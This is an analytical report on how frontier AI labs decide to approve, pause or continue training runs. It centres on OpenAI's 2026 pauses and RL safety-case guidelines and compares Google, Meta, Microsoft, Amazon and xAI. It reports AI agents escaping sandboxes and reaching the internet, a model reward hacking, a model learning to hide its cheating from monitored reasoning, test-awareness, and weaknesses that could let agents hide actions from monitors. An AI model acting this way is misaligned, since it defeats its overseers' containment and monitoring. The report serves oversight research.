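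Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped strengthened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. They could evidently find weaknesses that human engineers had missed, so this was a much more demanding test than a checklist of controls.

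OpenAI had said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not publish a numerical standard for that confidence, and it announced the restart three weeks after it happened. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

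### Whether the pauses were a serious check

OpenAI presents the pauses as evidence that it will slow down when its safeguards fall behind. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said in August. The pauses affected important work, and no regulator is known to have ordered them. They show that someone inside OpenAI could stop frontier training after the company had committed staff and chips to it.

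The August measures came late, since OpenAI staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". This criticism applies less to September, when OpenAI stopped work over an escape that caused no reported damage.

Other critics doubted that the pauses set OpenAI back much. After the September announcement, experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) questioned whether OpenAI would give up time to its rivals and suggested that it was partly seeking publicity. The company was preparing to list its shares, and a reputation for caution could help it with investors and regulators.

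The two pauses with known lengths lasted 25 days in total. Leaving all 50,000 chips in the earlier example idle for that time would have cost about $82 million, but OpenAI kept other work going and could have moved many of its chips to it. The company has cited "great cost and delays" to its research and, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, has also said that the pauses hurt its competitive position. It has not published a figure for either. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A desire for publicity does not easily explain why OpenAI abandoned a run, though it may well have influenced how the company described the pauses.

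Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard instead of waiting for a fixed period. This is a better test than counting days, but OpenAI did poorly by it in August, because the containment it had accepted failed within weeks. It had stronger evidence for its October restart. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

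Competition was already part of the debate. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI described its slowdown as "pacing", a word from the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Forlini writes that several leading safety experts signed the letter after the Hugging Face attack and that it called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too and that it urged governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development.

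Pachocki wanted such tools to work "across labs and across countries". The US government showed little interest in using them. In late September, while OpenAI's training was on hold, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

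## OpenAI's rules for approving reinforcement learning runs

On 28 September 2026, three days before it resumed training its most capable models, OpenAI published guidelines for approving frontier reinforcement learning runs. They are the most detailed public description of such a procedure at any AI company. The team planning a run writes a safety case, someone else writes a report criticizing it, and several senior leaders review the case, any of whom can refuse the run. The procedure does not cover pretraining, and OpenAI was still introducing it at the time of publication.

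It is not entirely clear whether the guidelines apply to starting a run or only to continuing one. OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Two Chinese news reports, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), describe a requirement that also applies before a run starts. OpenAI may have written "continuing" because its training was on hold that week, or because reinforcement learning continues the training of an existing model. If OpenAI meant the word literally, a new run could begin before anyone had reviewed it.

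### The safety case

The training team has to argue that the run is acceptably safe, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. 卜 describes what each part should contain.

In the alignment part, the team explains how it will avoid teaching the model bad habits. People and software review the training data, and the team adjusts the graders that score the model's attempts. Agents look for and repair broken tasks so that the model cannot earn a high score by cheating. The prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion had sometimes earned rewards this way. The team also tracks "metagaming", in which a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

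To contain agents, the team protects the sandbox and the research systems that host it with several layers of security, and testers keep attacking them to find gaps. OpenAI also stores unalterable records of what agents do in RL training, evaluations and internal use. Investigators would need these records if an agent tried to hide its actions.

The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of the kinds OpenAI knows about (high recall), which usually brings more false alarms. If monitors wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a run's 20 million attempts, staff would receive 2,000 false alarms, or about 29 a day over ten weeks. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline.

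The automatic pause deals with alerts that nobody reads. It would not have stopped OpenAI's hacking test in June, because the on-call staff responded to the alert from that test and let it continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August is better suited to that case.

Before OpenAI's guidelines, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the idea of a safety case to decisions to train AI systems as well as to deploy them. It distinguished four kinds of argument: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. OpenAI's sections on containment and monitoring are arguments about control, and its section on alignment is an argument about trustworthiness. OpenAI can hardly argue that its best models are unable to do serious harm,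 since it has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

### The dissenting report and the vetoes

Once the safety case is ready, another person writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the dissenter belongs to the training team. Someone from a different team would find it easier to object, because a teammate has the same deadline and probably the same manager. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team did a similar job for Claude Opus 4, but the report it criticised was used to decide on a release.

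The person who writes the dissenting report cannot stop the run, but each of the senior leaders who review the safety case can veto it alone. These leaders are a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Their veto is a much stronger check than the Preparedness Framework provides, since the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. But the framework gives the chief executive the final decision on the models it covers, and it is unclear whether he could overrule a veto.

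OpenAI also wants to hold the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to consider both in their performance reviews. This would give leaders a personal reason to take the safety case seriously. It might also tempt them to classify an incident as minor, though less so if OpenAI judges them on how they respond rather than on how many incidents occur.

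Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. Neither is reported to have a veto. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

The guidelines also cover investigations of serious misbehaviour. Researchers look for the cause by repeating training with one element removed, or by running the model many times from the same point to see how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's own researchers would thus study how the behaviour arose in training, which the terms of METR's July investigation excluded. Employees can request the original records and samples of the model's output, and OpenAI publishes its findings once the investigation ends. IT之家 adds that OpenAI should be able to trace every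 later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise, a misaligned model could affect runs that had passed their own reviews.

### A hypothetical run

Suppose a team plans a ten-week RL run in which a model will make 20 million attempts at tasks. In smaller runs with 2 million attempts, the model tried to break out of its sandbox 20 times. The sandbox stopped all 20 tries, and the monitors detected 19.

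The team therefore expects 200 escape attempts in the full run. It assumes that the sandbox will stop 99% of them and that the monitors will notice 95% of any escapes. It therefore expects 0.1 unnoticed escapes (200 × 0.01 × 0.05), or about a 10% chance of at least one.

The dissenting report argues that 20 blocked tries are too few to support a figure of 99%. A sandbox that failed 14% of the time would still block 20 tries in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). At that failure rate, the team should expect 28 escapes, 1.4 of them unnoticed. The team responds by attacking the sandbox 300 times. If the sandbox blocks every attack, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and the team can defend its estimate. The team still has to assume that its attacks are as good as those the model will invent.

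The dates in this table are invented, but the powers are the ones described in the guidelines.

| Time | Event | Who can refuse or stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks before the start | The team writes its safety case | The team, by dropping or changing its plan |
| 4 weeks before | The dissenting report disputes the 99% figure | Nobody yet; its author has no veto |
| 2 weeks before | The team attacks the sandbox 300 times and responds | The team, if an attack succeeds |
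| 1 week before | Senior leaders review the case | Any one of them |
| Week 3 of the run | Nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline | An automatic pause |
| Week 5 | A researcher finds a flaw in the sandbox software | OpenAI, by pausing every run that depends on it |

The reports on the guidelines do not say who approves a restart after a pause, which was also unclear in July. The obvious solution would be to send the revised safety case back to the same leaders, with a new dissenting report.

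### Status of the rules

OpenAI described the guidelines as its current best practices and expected them to change. It was already putting them into effect when it published them. The table gives each measure's status according to OpenAI's latest known statement about it.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of RL runs with tools, and the 30-minute rule | In force since August |
| Reviews before staff use and before release | In force by 18 November |
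| Safety cases | Being introduced in September; in use by 18 November |
| Dissenting reports, individual vetoes and performance reviews | Being introduced in September |
| A framework that turns the guidelines into rules | In preparation in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power | An aspiration |
| Capability thresholds shared by all frontier developers | Proposed on 30 November |

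OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for a training run or announced that a leader vetoed one. It is also unclear whether the runs that resumed on 1 October went through the new procedure first. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI thinks it should approve RL training, but weak evidence that it follows this process in practice.

### No equivalent for pretraining

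OpenAI's published rules contain no similar procedure for pretraining. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against severe harm during development only for models at or approaching the Critical level, and its Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers deployed models. A safety case could cover pretraining too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counts all training as development.

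OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting its approval rules at RL rather than pretraining. During pretraining, the main danger is theft, and there is little behaviour to contain or monitor. If OpenAI's leaders later refuse the RL run, the company still has the pretrained model.

But security against theft is one of the few things a reviewer can check properly before pretraining begins. By the time of an RL review, OpenAI may also have spent months and hundreds of millions of dollars on the model, which makes a refusal harder. Pretraining also matters more than it did a year ago, because OpenAI's models have been improving faster during pretraining. Anthropic has decided to delay its next pretraining run, which shows that a company can make a safety decision at this point.

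### Reviews between research, staff use and release

In November, OpenAI described how it manages risk throughout a model's life. Each model has to pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. At release, it adds protection against misuse by the public and against large-scale misalignment.

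The review before staff use fills a gap in the older procedure, which concentrated on release. It lets OpenAI keep a model in the sandbox if its behaviour in training was worrying. But the review happens when a model leaves research, so it cannot catch a dangerous model that stays there, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The safety case for the RL run is the more important check on such a model.

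OpenAI has also improved its ability to enforce a refusal. On 9 November, it announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. To enforce a veto fully, staff need to find every copy it covers, but in July they at first missed a checkpoint from the banned prototype's family.

### Shared thresholds for every company

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on 30 November that would extend approval beyond OpenAI. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI.

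OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure and calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which developers can forecast from small runs, so they could apply a perplexity threshold before pretraining starts, when they have no model to test. The threshold would cover pretraining, which OpenAI's RL guidelines leave out, but it would miss most of what a model gains from RL, so a company would need both kinds of rule to cover all of training.

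How soon a threshold took effect would depend heavily on the rate of improvement. If developers set the first threshold at a loss 0.05 below that of OpenAI's best current model, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the recent rate (0.05 ÷ 0.156 a year), but in more than two years at the rate that held until early 2026 (0.05 ÷ 0.022 a year).

Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. But Constantin notes that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is close to the truth about the post but too dismissive of the principle, because a numerical threshold checked by an inspector could stop a run.

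### Independence of the veto holders

Everyone who can veto a run at OpenAI has some responsibility for research, so none of them is fully independent of the research schedule. The leaders in charge of a run include research heads and vice presidents, according to IT之家, and one of the reviewers is also a research head or vice president. The same person could therefore be responsible for a run and able to veto it.

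The head of safety is more independent in principle, but the company's reporting lines reduce that independence. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentator's newsletter from July, describes a reorganisation that merged safety and research under Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. A head of safety who vetoed a run might be overriding her own manager. In a memo about the change, Chen wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that the demands on safety kept increasing.

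OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has argued for limits on training. According to eWeek, he also told reporters in August that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, partly to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. Commercial pressure adds to the urgency. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business ahead of an expected stock-market listing.

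Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions. Under that rule, a leader should not approve a doubtful run to meet a launch date. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because a leader who is motivated by the schedule can always give a technical reason for approving the run. The agreements also let the Safety and Security Committee require measures to reduce a risk.

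Having several vetoes is also less likely to stop a flawed run if everyone relies on the same information. If three leaders each looked separately for a serious flaw, and each had a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one found it would be 87.5% (1 − 0.5^3). If all three only read the training team's summary, the chance could be little better than 50%. The dissenting report helps by giving the leaders a second source. OpenAI could strengthen the procedure further by giving a veto to someone outside the research organisation, such as a member of the committee. That person would have less to lose by refusing a run, although they wouldn't know it as well.

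### Arguing about an unfinished model

Engineers normally write a safety case for a reactor or an aircraft whose design is largely fixed. An RL run changes the model throughout training to make it more capable, so evidence about the model from the start of the run may no longer hold by the eighth week. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each level of ability brings new complexity.

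*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is also critical, finding that work on safety cases for frontier AI has significant limitations compared with established practice in safety assurance.

This problem affects the three parts of OpenAI's case to different degrees. Containment is the easiest to argue because staff can attack the sandbox before the run begins. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to do this before it restarted training in October. But those agents use existing models, and the run is supposed to produce a better one, which might find weaknesses they missed.

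The argument from monitoring is weaker because it depends on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and Astra was already less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Alignment is the hardest to establish. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and even good results can't rule out rare failures. If staff saw no failures in 30,000 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence (3 ÷ 30,000). At that rate, the hypothetical run of 20 million attempts would include about 2,000 failures.

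The provision on new evidence helps only if someone discovers a distinct problem. A model that slowly becomes more capable might never produce one, even as the original safety case becomes less accurate. A team could avoid this by arguing only that the run is safe up to a certain point, such as two weeks of training or a set score on a hacking test. The approval would expire at that point, and the team would need a new safety case to continue. This limited argument can be fairly rigorous, although nobody can write a rigorous one about the finished model before it exists.

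### The dismissal of three safety employees

The procedure also depends on staff being willing to write a dissenting report that might delay an important run. On 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the guidelines, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety employees. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety-case programme. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

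OpenAI first said the three safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken its trust, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It later described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI's 9 October statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies.

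Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information about Astra to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but it remained in place. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

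Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the stated grounds a pretext. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. It told the US broadcaster NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR declined to comment.

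In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors inside the company and preserving staff's ability to monitor models. OpenAI also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information and often cannot discuss dismissals in detail. None of the three has said that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a training run, and the reason Wang reports is unrelated to a safety case. The dismissals are therefore not evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for a dissenting report.

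They could still discourage people from writing a dissenting report. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, and employees can become more careful without knowing what really happened. Assigning someone to write the report should help, because criticism is then part of that person's job. But by Korbak's account, talking to METR was also part of his job, and that did not protect him.

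Koch, who works for a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals expose the dangers of self-regulation. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left at about this time. He wrote that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

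The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could add a written guarantee for employees who write dissenting reports, and send their reports to the Safety and Security Committee unedited. The committee could also examine the evidence behind the three dismissals and publish its conclusion without revealing confidential details. Future dissenters would have more reason to trust the committee's conclusion than a memo from a research leader.

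## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI has an approval procedure for RL runs, but Google's published safety policy does not require anyone to approve a training run before it starts. Once a model becomes dangerous, the policy makes further training depend only on how well Google protects the weights. Meta and Microsoft have written that they would stop developing a model whose risks they could not control, while Amazon and xAI have promised only not to release such a model. A company may still review its runs under a procedure it has not published.

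### Google's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first policy. It covered models that could act autonomously, help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or speed up machine-learning research. In February 2025, version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Version 3.0 added large-scale manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.1 (Google, 2026) is dated 17 April 2026, and Google still used that version's terms when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October.

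The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines each CCL as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
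| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
| Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

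The security levels broadly follow RAND's five-level scale. Google added level 2+ in version 3.1 to deal with insiders and well-funded criminals. This level may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour.

Google's automation threshold is stricter than Anthropic's about cost. A model that could replace researchers at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's definition but not Google's.

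Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" harm short of severe harm. One concerns weapons. The other applies when a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from its own staff's use of the model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes these earlier levels but says the second is vaguely defined and the line between significant and severe harm is not explained.

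### Alert thresholds and the timing of tests

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to catch a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The framework gives no figure for the gap, so the scores in this example are invented. Suppose a score of 60% on a hacking test marks the CCL, and new versions of a model gain ten points between assessments. An alert threshold of 50% is just low enough, because a model that scores 49% will reach only 59% by the next assessment. If new versions start gaining 20 points, a model at 49% will reach 69% and pass the CCL without setting off the alert. Google would then have to lower the threshold to 40% or test more often, and the framework provides for both.

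An alert leads to a response plan. Google's staff assess how close the model is to the CCL, consult outside experts if needed, and usually apply safeguards. If they judge that the risk is still acceptable and the CCL still distant, they can change the alert threshold instead. Google can continue training while it decides. Anthropic's first policy allowed a similar correction, but only while training was paused and with the board's approval.

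The framework requires a full assessment before Google first releases a new model outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google runs a lighter check after post-training, the stage that follows pretraining and includes RL, to see whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment. Version 3.0 also listed the end of a pretraining run as a possible time to test, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of published policies. The corresponding passage in version 3.1 mentions only post-training. Google still promises to manage risk on checkpoints throughout development "as appropriate", so its staff may well test a model when pretraining ends, but the framework does not require this.

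Google also counts versions as one model if they get their basic abilities from the same "foundational training run". If a new RL run makes a released model much more capable, Google treats the result as another version and must first decide whether the improvement is large enough for a full assessment. That decision can matter a lot because RL can produce large improvements, as the gain from GPT-4o to o3 illustrates.

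### Conditions for continuing a run

Google considers a model safe enough for further development and deployment if it has not reached any critical or tracked capability level. If a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), the conditions for proceeding depend on what Google wants to do next.

| Next step | Model at a misuse CCL | Model at a research CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new training run | No stated condition | No stated condition |
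| Train the model further | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| Ordinary internal use | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| High-risk internal use | Adequate security | Adequate security, safeguards on the model's use and a reviewed safety case |
| General release | Adequate security, safeguards on the model's use and a reviewed safety case | The same |

High-risk internal use means letting staff use a model for work that could make severe harm possible, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. Google requires a review before such use begins, while many policies require less for models that won't be released to the public. But the framework would not clearly have required this review for a model like OpenAI's July prototype. If Google regarded tests of a research model as development, Google would need only adequate security. It would need a safety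 case only if the model had reached a research CCL and Google classified the tests as high-risk internal use.

Google does not require extra safeguards for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon if the model is only used inside the company. It says background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its employees. Anthropic's early policy was stricter and applied its Deployment Standard to internal use too.

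The security condition is therefore the only one that could stop a run, and Google can satisfy it in several ways. Suppose staff find in the sixth week of a run that the model has crossed the research acceleration level. Google recommends level 3 security for such a model, but the cluster is only at level 2+. Google could wait until the cluster reached level 3. It could also judge level 2+ to be adequate, for example because a rival's similar model was no better protected. The framework also allows weaker security if Google concludes that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks.

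METR nevertheless counts Google among the eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. That is a fair reading of version 3.0, because Google should presumably stop developing a model that fails the conditions for acceptable "further development". But Google does not say this explicitly. The word "pause" does not appear in version 3.1, and Google does not explain what staff should do with a run in progress if its security falls short.

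The conditions also seem to have become narrower. For a model that had reached the research CCL, the passage METR quotes from version 3.0 listed both security and safeguards on use as conditions for further development or deployment, without exempting development from either. In version 3.1, Google added that safeguards on use are not required for "further development". This may only have made an existing practice explicit, since many of these safeguards, such as suspending a customer's account, make no sense for a model in training. But monitoring and limits on what the model can access do make sense during training, and OpenAI now applies both to its RL runs.

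### Who decides at Google

Google can go ahead with a release or a high-risk internal deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not identify this body in version 3.1, whose one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating a problem. The GovAI commentary criticises Google for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that outsiders have no defined role, since Google may consult them "as needed".

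Google DeepMind has two councils that might perform this function, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council, which work together. Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, that council's task is to protect the company's "processes, systems and research" against extreme risks from future AI systems. Research includes training, so the council could plausibly review a planned run. But Google DeepMind does not describe it as having a veto, and the framework mentions neither council. The framework also uses "Google" where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind", so someone at the parent company may make the final decision.

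There is some evidence that safety enters into Google's decisions about training. In a 2024 update on responsible AI, Google wrote that it was using a proposed early-warning system for dangerous abilities to inform decisions about "responsible model training". Google had therefore at least connected the tests with training, but it is unclear whether anyone must review the results before a run begins, and whether that person can refuse to let it start. Google must also have some process for assigning a large block of chips, and a safety check could be part of it. Outsiders would learn more from the minutes of a meeting where those chips were assigned, or from a named official's description of one, than from another version of Google's safety framework.

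### What Google disclosed about training Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) mainly provides evidence about a release review. It compares the model with the critical and tracked levels, and outside testers examined the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google also checked for deliberate underperformance in the weapons tests. This check matters for any policy based on thresholds, because a model that deliberately underperforms can score below a threshold it has actually reached.

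The report bears on future runs because it assesses whether AI is accelerating Google's research and development. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. A month later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Google's acceleration level applies only after a model "has been used" to speed up progress, whereas Anthropic also counts expected acceleration. Google's definition gives less warning, since faster progress will already have shaped the next model by the time the company meets it.

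Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. They also report that in a separate training run, Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The run was small and "not part of any production model", according to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

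The model learned to mention its cheating less often. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicated cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

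These figures show how a continuation review could miss a rise in cheating. Suppose there are 100 cases of cheating at the start, 89 visible in the reasoning and 11 silent. If the 26% increase applies to the number of cases, there are 126 at the end, 80 visible and 46 silent. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would see cheating fall by about a tenth when it had risen by about a quarter.

A launch review could have caught this mistake, because staff can inspect before training starts what a grader will see. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That is a useful training rule, but Google has not said who checks that each run follows it.

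Other problems become apparent only with better tests. In a comparison Cheng posted, Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the benchmark did not yet exist. Google may require monitoring of a model's reasoning for high-risk internal use, so it faces the same difficulty OpenAI had with Astra.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

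The wording in this table comes from METR's comparison of December 2025. Meta has since replaced the version of its policy that METR examined.

| Company | Does the policy provide for stopping development? | Trigger | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (version 1.1) | Yes | The model uniquely enables a route to catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | "we will stop development" |
| Microsoft | Yes | Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce | "we will pause development and deployment" |
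| Amazon | No, only for withholding release | The model crosses a critical threshold, and safeguards do not reduce the risk enough | "we will not deploy the model" |
| xAI | No, only for conditions on release | The model fails a numerical test | "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" |

None of these rules identifies the person who decides. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon write that "we" will act, and xAI refers to "our" criteria. METR found provisions on accountability in all 12 policies it compared, so a company may assign the decision elsewhere in its policy. None of the four companies is known to have stopped a training run under its policy, though outsiders could easily miss a short stop.

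Microsoft's pause rule is the broadest. It can apply to any risk the company identifies while carrying out its policy, and the pause lasts until ways to reduce the risk "evolve to meet" it. The rule can take effect during a run because staff make a quicker, initial assessment during pretraining. They repeat it when pretraining ends, before deployment and at least every six months. A model with frontier-level abilities then gets a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical in areas such as weapons and autonomy. Microsoft aims to keep the risk at medium after safeguards. These are checks on continuing a run, and the passages METR quotes do not include an approval to start one.

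Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, once development stopped, staff would first reduce the risk as far as they could, then look for other obstacles that would prevent the catastrophe even with the model's help. If they found any, Meta would add the new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. Otherwise, development would stay on hold until Meta had adequate safeguards. This sequence is sensible because a model can help with one step of building a weapon while the other steps remain too hard. It also let Meta revise its criteria while a valuable model was on hold.

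In April 2026 Meta published version 2 of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new policy significantly more rigorous. Adding loss of control gives Meta a reason to examine a model earlier, because a model can escape before its release. METR's finding that Meta would stop development is about the earlier version.

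Amazon tests its models during training as well as before deployment. If a model crosses a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, Amazon promises to add safeguards and security measures. If it fails to do so, it must not release the model. Under the rule METR quotes, Amazon could still discover a dangerous ability halfway through a run, fail to control it and finish the run.

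xAI uses numbers where the others use judgment. A model may answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Outsiders can check a numerical rule more easily than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently", provided the company publishes its results on time, which xAI did not do for Grok 4.

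Both limits are lenient. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. If a model answered a dangerous question 4% of the time, and each rewording counted as an independent attempt, a user who tried 20 wordings would have about a 56% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.96^20). The limits are conditions for deployment, so a model that failed them could still be trained further.

### Smaller and Chinese developers

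Some of the clearest conditions on further training come from companies that have not trained the largest models. Magic, a coding-AI developer, promised to test its models on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of each training run. Once a model scored above 50%, Magic would have to add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards to its policy before "substantial further model development". This is close to a condition for starting the next run, because the score is available before that run begins. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, promised to pause developing a model's capabilities if it could not reach the required level of security. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, but METR found no condition for halting development in Naver's policy.

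Firm promises are easier for these companies to make, at least for now, because a developer whose models are far from a threshold can commit to stopping there without expecting to do so soon. Anthropic first promised to pause in similar circumstances.

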